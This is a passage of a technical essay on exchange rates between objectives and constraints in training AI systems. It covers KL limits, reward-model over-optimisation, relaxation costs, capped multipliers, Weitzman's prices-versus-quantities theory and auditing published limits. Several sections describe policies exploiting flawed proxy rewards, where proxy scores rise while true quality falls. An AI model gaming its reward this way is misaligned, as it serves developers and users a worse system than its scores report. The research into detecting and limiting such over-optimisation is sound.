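Past a limit of 4, loosening the limit further still raises the proxy reward, so λ is positive, but the true reward falls. λ declines smoothly from 0.6 at a limit of 1 to 0.2 at a limit of 9, with nothing to mark the peak in true reward at 4. Over that range the proxy reward triples, while the true reward is the same at 9 as at 1.

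According to the table, a developer who wants the highest gold score should set the KL coefficient to 0.3, because that weight stops the policy at a divergence of 4, where the true value of a little more drift is zero. The developer may not mind drift at all. The coefficient compensates for a flaw in the reward model, so it would be wrong to infer that the developer values closeness to the original model at 0.3 units of reward per unit of divergence.

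The multiplier interpretation holds only if the policy earns as much proxy reward as its KL limit allows, but Gao and colleagues ran most of their training without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy earned more proxy reward at a given divergence with no measurable gain in gold reward, so even more of its apparent reward would be illusory. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

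### Why the true rate changes sign

Not every flaw in a reward model can make the true rate negative. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues prove that the share of any gain in proxy score that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

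If quality has a variance of 3 and noise a variance of 1, three quarters of the gain is real, so dG/dR is 0.75 and the true rate is 0.75λ. The correction is the same at every threshold and never negative.

A falling gold score needs a different explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike any that the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may reward length without limit, even when more words make an answer worse. As optimisation pushes responses further from the training data, dG/dR shrinks and can fall below zero.

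In the fitted curves, random noise mostly lowers a and unfamiliar responses mostly raise b. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more preference data generally improved the gold scores. The peak came at almost the same divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. These are only two sizes, but if the pattern is general, a KL limit that suits one language model may also suit a larger one trained on the same reward model.

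Collecting fresh judgements should move the peak. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who retrains the reward model k times at equal intervals of d, and assume that a and b stay the same each time. The gold score becomes d(a − b·ln(d/k)). Setting its slope to zero puts the peak at k times the original d, and so at k² times the original divergence. With two rounds, the true rate would stay positive for limits up to four times as loose. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula must fail for large k, and they did not test it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* studies the connection between data and drift in theory, treating preference data and divergence as separate budgets. It notes that earlier work often took the proxy as given.

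The KL limit at which the true rate changes sign depends on the optimisation method. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and it over-optimised more slowly. A multiplier of 0.3 per unit of divergence could therefore occur well before the gold score peaks with one method and after it peaks with the other.

Later experiments found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the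 effect with openly available models. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the preference data, roughly the rate at which human judges disagree.

Coste and colleagues also show how much the KL coefficient needed depends on the quality of the measure. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. With five reward models and a cautious way of combining their scores, such as taking the lowest, 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss. In the invented example, the right coefficient causes no loss because it stops the policy exactly at the peak. A coefficient of 0.2 probably held the real policy well short of its peak, or slowed its training so much that it did not get there in the 3,000 steps allowed.

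### Capping the reward itself

A developer can limit the proxy reward instead of drift. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues did this with two rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as that line, such as asking a question or giving information.

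As a stand-in for true quality, they used the average of six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the original text and three of variety. When they maximised either reward alone, this score rose and then fell. They called the reward value at the peak the proxy point. The two rewards are correlated, so the best combination differed from the two separate peaks. To find it, they fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all these runs and took its highest point, which gave thresholds of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

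They then tried several ways of using the thresholds:

| Objective | Constraint on each reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the original model | Equal to its threshold | Best at the end of training |
| Stay close to the original model | At least its threshold | Nearly as good |
| Maximise the weighted rewards, with a drift penalty | At most its threshold | Worse than the other two |

The method in the last row most closely resembles the caps in earlier sections. It kept both rewards below their limits, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute its weaker performance to unstable training. They compared all three methods with ordinary training under fixed weights of 1 on intent and 0.5 on METEOR. They chose these weights after ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. The methods in the first two rows beat the fixed weights. In runs three times as long,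 the equality method also held its evaluation score more steadily than the fixed weights did.

In the constrained methods, the multipliers are weights that change during training. The program squeezes them into a bounded range, then gives the two rewards weights of m₁ and m₂ and closeness to the original model a weight of 2 − m₁ − m₂. Suppose both rewards are below their thresholds and m₁ and m₂ are 0.8. Closeness then has a weight of 0.4, so a unit of either reward offsets 2 units of drift. If intent reaches its threshold first and m₁ falls to 0.2, the weight on closeness rises to 1. A unit of intent then offsets only 0.2 units of drift, and a unit of METEOR offsets 0.8. Under the equality constraint, a weight can also become negative, and training then pushes a reward that has passed its threshold back down.

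Fixed weights would have kept one unit of intent worth two of METEOR throughout, even after one stopped tracking quality. But the final multipliers, at the top of the fitted surface, measure how much drift it takes to reach the thresholds. They are no better than fixed weights as an estimate of what intent and METEOR are worth, because a small increase in either threshold at that point has no effect on the evaluation score, so the true value of more reward is zero.

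If the thresholds are at a peak, moving them either way should lower the evaluation score. Moskovitz and colleagues tested the equality method with thresholds 10 per cent lower, with thresholds 10 per cent higher, and with thresholds based on the two separate peaks, and all three did worse. This is good evidence that they found a peak of their evaluation score, though they used the same score to choose the thresholds and to judge them. They also selected the score's six components so that over-optimisation would occur, and did not intend the score to model human preferences. The experiment shows that constraints can stop over-optimisation where it exists, but not how often it exists or where people would place the thresholds.

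Finding a proxy point requires some measure of true quality, which the multiplier doesn't provide. Moskovitz and colleagues greatly reduced the total computation by adjusting the thresholds during a single run while checking the evaluation score. This version performed well, although it sometimes settled on a local peak. The range of achievable thresholds was small enough that a starting guess had a fair chance of being reasonable.

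Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, question whether the size of the reward is the right thing to limit. They used Moskovitz and colleagues' method as one of their baselines and argue that it is too conservative. A high score may come from a good response or from one that the reward model cannot score reliably, and a limit on the score treats both cases alike. A KL penalty has a similar weakness, since it discourages all movement away from the original model.

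To separate the two cases, they estimated which tokens could plausibly occur at each point of a response in the reward model's training data. They called a response supported if it contained only such tokens. The proxy agreed with a gold model on 75.9 per cent of pairs of supported responses, compared with 58.1 per cent for unsupported ones and the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on, which fits Gao and colleagues' explanation of the falling gold score.

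Their own method gives any unsupported token the lowest possible value and leaves the others unchanged. They report that it prevented over-optimisation better than the baselines. If so, dG/dR should stay closer to constant, because the policy remains where the reward model is fairly accurate, and this would help anyone interpreting a multiplier. With an accuracy of 76 per cent, however, λ and the true rate could still differ considerably.

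### Two judges of the same trade

When the true quantities are unknown, comparing two imperfect measures can still show whether an exchange rate depends on which measure is used. Chittepu and colleagues made such a comparison when they tested LARA, which picks the response with the highest r − λc. They scored the Llama model's responses to 1,024 prompts at multipliers of 0, 0.6 (the calibrated value), and 2.0.

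Two of the judges were dedicated reward and cost models with 7 billion parameters each, different from those used to pick the responses. By their scores, the responses were very harmful at λ = 0, the calibrated value gave the best balance, and raising λ to 2.0 reduced helpfulness for only a marginal gain in harmlessness. The third judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, and its ratings hardly changed between the three values of λ.

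Chittepu and colleagues explain the difference by the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Across all the methods and multipliers they tested, it was 0.73 under GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 under the dedicated models. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities into an overall rating of the response. Such a judge is not very sensitive to one quality improving at the expense of the other, so they recommend the dedicated models for assessing the trade-off.

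Merging the qualities hides a trade only when the gain and the loss are about equal on the judge's scale. Suppose the judge adds 0.8 points to each rating for every point of the other quality. If a higher λ lowers helpfulness by 1 and raises harmlessness by 1, the helpfulness rating falls by only 0.2 and the harmlessness rating rises by only 0.2. If harmlessness instead rises by 3 while helpfulness falls by 1, the helpfulness rating rises by 1.4 and the harmlessness rating by 2.2, which is easy to see.

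By the dedicated scores, raising λ from 0 to 0.6 removed a lot of harm, while raising it from 0.6 to 2.0 mostly removed helpfulness. A judge that merged the two qualities should probably have given higher ratings after the first increase and lower ones after the second. GPT-4o-mini was able to detect changes in harmlessness elsewhere, since its harmlessness ratings improved as λ rose with three methods that apply λ to each token instead of choosing between whole responses.

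A correlation of 0.73 also doesn't prove that GPT-4o-mini confuses the two qualities, because the figure pools very different methods, and some may really be better than others at both. Nor is a low correlation necessarily a sign of good judgement. For example, a method that produces garbled text could deserve low marks for helpfulness and still be scored as harmless by a cost model.

Alternatively, the dedicated judges may exaggerate the differences. Chittepu and colleagues trained the models that pick the responses on BeaverTails, a set of human judgements, and the dedicated judges come from the research group that published BeaverTails. The two sets of models may therefore share mistakes. If so, choosing responses with a low cost score would also lower the judges' cost scores, even if the responses were no safer. GPT-4o-mini would share fewer of those mistakes, so its ratings would show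 less improvement.

If GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness, the multiplier of 0.6 may be a reasonable exchange rate between them. If the dedicated models exaggerate, some of the harm that the multiplier penalizes is not real, and users give up helpfulness for less safety than the scores suggest. GPT-4o-mini's ratings cannot supply an alternative rate, because the changes in helpfulness and harmlessness are both close to zero and their ratio would be mostly noise. Human ratings of the same responses at all three multipliers would help to decide between the explanations.

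## Fixing the exchange rate instead of the threshold

Most of the systems described so far fix a threshold and let training find the exchange rate. A developer can instead fix the rate, as a weight, and accept whatever level of the constrained quantity results. An intermediate option is to decide in advance how much to relax the limit as the rate rises. In the two-task example, a limit of 8 incidents and a weight of 8 points per incident produce identical behaviour at first, but the behaviours differ as soon as the agent or the task changes.

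### Paying to loosen a limit

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, worked out the intermediate option. The developer states a limit τ and a relaxation cost h(u), which is the number of points the agent must gain to justify loosening the limit by u. Training then chooses the behaviour and the loosening together, maximising

R − h(u), subject to C ≤ τ + u and u ≥ 0.

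Loosening the limit a little further gains λ per unit and costs h′(u), the slope of the relaxation cost. The limit therefore stops moving where

λ = h′(u).

Suppose the limit in the two-task example is 8 and the relaxation cost is h(u) = 2u². Loosening the limit by u lowers the multiplier to 8 − u, and the slope of h is 4u. The two are equal at u = 1.6, so the agent causes 9.6 incidents and the multiplier is 6.4. The agent earns 115.5 points, or 110.4 after subtracting the relaxation cost, compared with 104 under a strict limit.

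The table applies the two changes in ability from earlier sections to each design.

| Design | Original agent | Points doubled | Incidents halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 8 | 8 incidents, rate 8 | 8 incidents, rate 16 | 8 incidents, rate 0 |
| Weight of 8 | 8 incidents, rate 8 | 12 incidents, rate 8 | 6 incidents, rate 8 |
| Limit of 8 with h(u) = 2u² | 9.6 incidents, rate 6.4 | 10.7 incidents, rate 10.7 | 8 incidents, rate 0 |

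With a relaxation cost, a rise in the agent's payoffs raises both the number of incidents and the exchange rate, each by less than if the other were fixed. The limit can loosen but not tighten, so when the agent becomes safer, the fixed weight reduces incidents to 6 while the limit stays at 8. The relaxation cost is measured in points, so a developer who doubles the scoring scale also has to double h, or the limit will loosen merely because the scale changed.

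Hounie and colleagues prove that a balance exists if the trade-off curve is concave and h is convex, smooth and increasing. As the limit loosens, the multiplier falls and h′ rises, so the two must meet. If h is strictly convex, they meet at only one value of u. The concavity requirement rules out problems like the cosine example.

A balance exists even if no behaviour can meet the original limit. In that case, the multiplier in the ordinary primal-dual loop would grow without bound, which Ramirez and colleagues regard as a useful warning that the constraint cannot be satisfied. With a relaxation cost, the limit loosens until the agent can meet it, and the warning is a large u.

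The training algorithm needs one extra step, which raises u when λ is above h′(u) and lowers it when λ is below. With a quadratic cost, h(u) = au², this step is unnecessary because the best loosening for a given multiplier is λ/(2a). *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) requires each layer of a transformer to reduce the error by a set share, and uses a quadratic cost to let some layers fall short. In the two-task example, the quadratic cost adds λ²/8 to the dual function, which moves its minimum from λ = 8 to λ = 6.4.

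### The shape of the relaxation cost

Increasing the coefficient a makes the limit stricter.

| a | Incidents | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 8.04 | 7.96 |

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, use such a coefficient when fine-tuning language models. Their limits apply to individual prompts instead of averages. For example, the probability of refusal must be at least a certain level for every unsafe prompt and at most a certain level for every safe one. A few odd prompts could make such limits very restrictive, so they let each prompt's limit loosen, with a quadratic penalty on the amount. They considered allowing a small share of prompts to break the limit, but that would treat a huge violation the same as a tiny one.

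A quadratic penalty has a slope of zero at u = 0, so loosening an active limit slightly adds almost no penalty, and any active limit loosens a little. A developer who wants the limit to stay fixed when the multiplier is moderate needs a penalty with a positive slope at u = 0. With h(u) = 10u + u², the limit stays at 8 incidents as long as the multiplier there is no more than 10. If the agent's points double, the multiplier at 8 incidents is 16, and the limit loosens by 1.5 incidents, at which point the multiplier and the slope of the penalty both equal 13.

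Hounie and colleagues point out that a fixed weight and a hard limit are both extreme cases of a penalty on loosening the limit. If every unit of loosening carries the same penalty of w points, the multiplier equals w whenever the limit is loosened, as with a fixed weight. If any loosening carries an infinite penalty, the limit is hard.

### Whose limits give way

Hounie and colleagues tested relaxation costs in federated learning, where separate clients train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client's loss had to stay within a small margin of the average. A single margin is hard to choose in advance, and a few clients with unusual data can hold back all the others. With a quadratic cost, the margin widened most for clients whose data contained more of the rare classes.

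They then ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared those with the same rank. Across four settings, accuracy was higher with the relaxation cost than with fixed limits at 77 to 94 per cent of ranks. The largest gain in each setting was 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points, while the largest drop was 9.1 to 23.3 points.

Hounie and colleagues intended this result, since they wanted to sacrifice outliers to benefit the majority. But the constraint was meant to stop the model from serving some clients much worse than others. Clients whose limits are hard to meet may be the ones who most need protection, and a uniform relaxation cost loosens the limits that restrain the model most. A developer could use a steeper cost for those clients, but would first have to decide that protecting them was worth more.

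Relaxation is easier to defend when the original limits were guesses. In a second experiment, Hounie and colleagues required an image classifier to keep working when images were rotated, shifted or rescaled, and set the same limit for all three changes. They built datasets containing only some of these changes, and relaxation loosened the limits less for the changes that were present. On shifted digits, test accuracy was 94.6 per cent without constraints, 93.7 with fixed limits and 95.2 with relaxation. Relaxation was the most accurate of the three on all five versions of the digits, though it beat fixed limits by only 0.1 percentage points on the unaltered version.

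Suitable limits are also uncertain in other problems. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) limits a forecast's error at different points in the future and loosens those limits until the marginal gain equals the marginal relaxation cost. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, searches for a policy and its limits together when the developer cannot specify suitable limits before training.

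### Capped multipliers

A developer can create a relaxation cost without meaning to by capping the multiplier. In the earlier example, a cap of 5 lets the two-task agent cause 11 incidents, although the settings list a limit of 8. Keeping that limit and adding the relaxation cost h(u) = 5u gives the same result.

A higher maximum can have no effect at first but later cause the agent to exceed the limit. With a maximum of 10, the original agent respects the limit of 8, because that requires a multiplier of 8. If an upgrade doubles the agent's points, respecting the limit requires a multiplier of 16. The multiplier stops at 10, and the agent again causes 11 incidents.

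Some constrained versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, bound the multiplier to keep training stable, but developers can prevent instability without restricting the exchange rate. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* reweights reward and cost together so that their combined value stays within bounds. If the program does this by dividing both weights by 1 + λ, cost still has λ times the weight of reward, and λ can rise as far as the cost limit requires. But if the program never gives cost a weight above 0.9 or reward a weight below 0.1, the rate cannot exceed 9, and the policy may exceed the limit if meeting it requires a higher rate.

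In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) impose a limit on every data point, each with its own multiplier, and deliberately cap the multipliers. They prove that capping all the multipliers at γ gives the dual of a problem in which any point can exceed its limit for a penalty of γ per unit. Because the penalty is linear, it encourages solutions that break a few limits and satisfy the rest.

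Boero and colleagues cap the multipliers for a statistical reason. A data point's multiplier is the sensitivity of the objective to that point's limit, divided by the probability of encountering such a point. A rare kind of data that strongly affects the result therefore has a very large multiplier, and the training sample may not include any of it. Their bound on the error from using a finite sample has a term proportional to the cap γ, so a lower cap makes the result more reliable but loosens the limits further.

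One of their examples shows how a multiplier can become infinite. The task is to choose a number θ as close to 1 as possible, minimising (θ − 1)², without exceeding x, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only a θ of zero or less is safe for every x, so the best choice is zero. All the sensitivity is concentrated at x = 0, a single point with no probability. If every x is equally likely and the multipliers are capped at γ, the best choice becomes

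θ = 2/(2 + γ).

A cap of 8 gives θ = 0.2, which breaks the limit for a fifth of all values of x. Reducing that share to 1 per cent requires a cap of 198.

Boero and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a coding task. The tasks came from two benchmarks, and HumanEval supplied far fewer training examples than MBPP. When they limited the loss on every example, the HumanEval examples received larger multipliers, as the theory predicts. With a cap of 1 on the multipliers, the results differed from ordinary training as follows:

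| Benchmark | Change in loss | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP | +41.1% | −0.7% |

The loss on MBPP rose mostly on examples that the classifier still got right. These figures compare capped constraints with no constraints, so they do not isolate the cap's effect. The uncapped version was better at preventing very large losses and kept nearly all test examples below a loss of 1.5, which is consistent with the cap loosening the limits.

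Climate economists have proposed the same arrangement as a policy that limits emissions but sells extra permits at a published trigger price. Emitters therefore know the price at which they can exceed the limit. Few people would look for an equivalent among the stability settings of a training program.

### Prices and quantities under uncertainty

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives the standard theory of whether to fix a limit or a rate. It considers a planner who can control an activity by setting either a quantity or a price. With full knowledge the two are equivalent, and choosing the right price requires the same information as choosing the right quantity. The choice matters when the planner is uncertain about costs and can't revise the decision for a while. A developer who sets a limit or a weight before an expensive training run is in a similar position.

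Suppose the slope of V in the two-task example is 16 + s − τ, where s is 4 or −4 with equal probability and the developer does not know which. Suppose also that each incident does 8 points of harm. The best number of incidents is then 8 on average, so the developer could set a limit of 8 incidents or a weight of 8 points per incident.

If s is 4, the ideal number of incidents is 12. The agent reaches 12 under the weight but stops at 8 under the limit. The ninth incident would have gained up to 4 points more than the harm it did, and this surplus shrinks to zero by the twelfth, so the loss under the limit is 4 × 4/2 = 8 points. If s is −4, the ideal number is 4, and allowing 8 also loses 8 points. The average loss is therefore 8 points under the limit and zero under the weight.

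Now suppose that marginal harm rises with the number of incidents and equals 8 + 3(τ − 8). The ideal number is then 9 if s is 4 and 7 if s is −4. The limit of 8 is wrong by only one incident and loses 2 points. A weight of 8 still leads the agent to 12 or 4 incidents, which is wrong by three and loses 18 points. (The formula gives negative harm below about 5.3 incidents, which is unrealistic. Treating harm as zero there would reduce the weight's average loss only to 16.7.)

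Weitzman's formula gives the difference directly. Let k be the rate at which the multiplier falls as the limit loosens, m the rate at which marginal harm rises, and σ² the variance of s. In the terms used here,

average advantage of the weight over the limit = σ²(k − m)/(2k²).

In the example, σ² is 16 and k is 1. With constant harm, m is 0 and the advantage is 8 points. With rising harm, m is 3 and the advantage is −16 points, the difference between losses of 2 and 18. The formula is exact when the multiplier and marginal harm are both linear, and approximate otherwise.

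A developer should therefore fix the rate if marginal harm changes more slowly than the multiplier, and fix the limit if marginal harm changes faster. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) finds that the same rule holds for each jurisdiction when several control pollution and respond to one another, provided their uncertainties are independent.

More uncertainty about s increases the loss from choosing the wrong design but does not change which design is better. Uncertainty about harm does not appear in the formula because it hurts both designs equally, as long as it is unrelated to s. If the most valuable work also tends to be the most dangerous, the comparison shifts towards the limit, because a fixed weight would let the agent do more of that work just when it should do less.

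The rule supports a limit when marginal harm rises abruptly at some critical level. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. He also warns against setting a price when marginal costs are nearly flat, since a slight error in the price then changes the quantity enormously. The two-policy example is an extreme case, in which changing the weight from 9.99 to 10.01 switches the operator from always reckless to always careful. Weitzman concludes that prices can go disastrously wrong in more circumstances than quantities can, and expects planners to prefer quantities in many of them.

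A common weight does better against separate limits when there are many independent agents. Suppose n agents divide the work of the single agent above, each with its own independent value of s, and harm depends on the total number of incidents. If marginal harm rises at 3 points per incident, the weight's advantage over separate limits is 8 − 24/n. Separate limits are better for one or two agents, the two methods are equal for three, and the weight is better for four or more. The weight lets the agents that gain most from incidents cause more of them, while the agents' individual errors partly cancel out in the total.

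A single limit on the total also has the first of these benefits if agents can transfer allowance to one another. The weight does worse than this shared limit by 16/n, a gap that shrinks as agents are added but never disappears. Much of the apparent case for a fixed rate is therefore a case against separate limits.

Weitzman saw no reason in principle to consider only a single price or a single quantity. A planner could also announce a two-tier price or a whole schedule, but Weitzman set these options aside because complicated instructions take a lot of work to draw up and are hard to follow. A training program can easily follow a schedule. The table gives the average loss for the single agent under four designs.

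| Design | Constant harm | Rising harm |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Weight of 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Limit of 8, multiplier capped at 11 | 6.25 | 1 |
| Strict limit, relaxation cost equal to harm | 0 | 0 |

A well-chosen cap on the multiplier improves on the plain limit in both cases, because it lets the agent exceed the limit when incidents turn out unusually profitable. In the last row, the limit must start below the lowest ideal number of incidents, because relaxation can only raise it. For example, with rising harm, a limit of 6 and h(u) = 2u + 1.5u² lead the agent to 9 incidents if s is 4 and 7 if s is −4.

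The harm is hard to know. Hounie and colleagues did not base their quadratic costs on an estimate of it, and instead treat the coefficient as a setting that adjusts the balance between better performance and stricter limits. A developer who tunes the coefficient until the results look acceptable has chosen an exchange rate by trial and error, much as they would with a fixed weight.

### Auditing a limit and auditing a rate

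Weitzman's formula leaves out politics, but he notes that it can matter who sets the price or the quantity. If a government agency sets prices while the legislature sets quantities, prices will be more flexible but may be more vulnerable to special interests. Ramirez and colleagues have a similar worry about weights, since lowering one can look like routine tuning.

Their answer is to state a limit, which other people can check and challenge. Suppose a classifier should have no fairness gap between groups. A developer who uses a weight instead of a limit could lower the weight, allow a small gap in return for more accuracy, and then report only the accuracy. Anyone with access to the classifier could still measure the gap, but they would have no stated limit to compare it with.

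A low maximum on the multiplier can also look like tuning. But if the developer has published a limit of 8 incidents, anyone who counts 11 can tell that the constraint has been relaxed, even without knowing the cause, which supports Ramirez and colleagues' argument. They concede that a system can meet a limit on its training data and exceed it on new data, so incidents have to be counted in conditions like those in which people will use the system.

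Relaxation costs make auditing harder. An agent that causes 9.6 incidents under a nominal limit of 8 may be working as designed. To check this, an auditor would need to know the relaxation cost and confirm that the multiplier equals that cost's slope. A developer who published only the nominal limit would be promising a stricter limit than the design enforces.

A limit leaves the exchange rate unstated, which is the obvious objection to Ramirez and colleagues. They count it as an advantage that training learns the trade-off and nobody has to choose it by hand, but this also means that nobody has to defend it. As the agent improves, the rate can double, which might justify loosening the limit. The rate can also fall to zero, which might justify tightening the limit, since it no longer prevents anything even if the company still advertises it. Someone who knows only the limit cannot tell which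 has happened.

The reply does not justify using a fixed weight, which sets the exchange rate between the objective and the harm without specifying the amount of harm. It suggests reporting both the exchange rate and the amount of harm, along with the measured loss in the objective.

| Stated limit | Measured incidents | Exchange rate | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | The limit restrains the agent |
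| 8 | 8 | 16 | The agent now has more to gain from a looser limit |
| 20 | 16 | 0 | The limit prevents nothing |
| 8 | 11 | 5 | The agent breaks the limit, perhaps because of a capped multiplier |

Reports on several versions of a system would be more useful than a report on one. If the rate kept rising under the same limit, outsiders could expect growing commercial pressure to loosen the limit. If the rate fell to zero, they could ask why the developer had not tightened the limit, since tightening it slightly would sacrifice almost nothing.

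The rate is harder to check than the limit. An outsider with access to the system can count incidents, but checking the rate requires training logs or new training runs. Developers who want a looser limit also have a reason to report a high rate, and they have some freedom in how they calculate it. In the two-response example, including the drift penalty raises the rate from 1 to 3.2. A developer could avoid most of this ambiguity by reporting results at neighbouring limits, such as 95.5 points at 7 incidents, 104 at 8 and 111.5 at 9. Readers could then calculate the rate themselves, and an auditor could test it by retraining the agent at one of the other limits.
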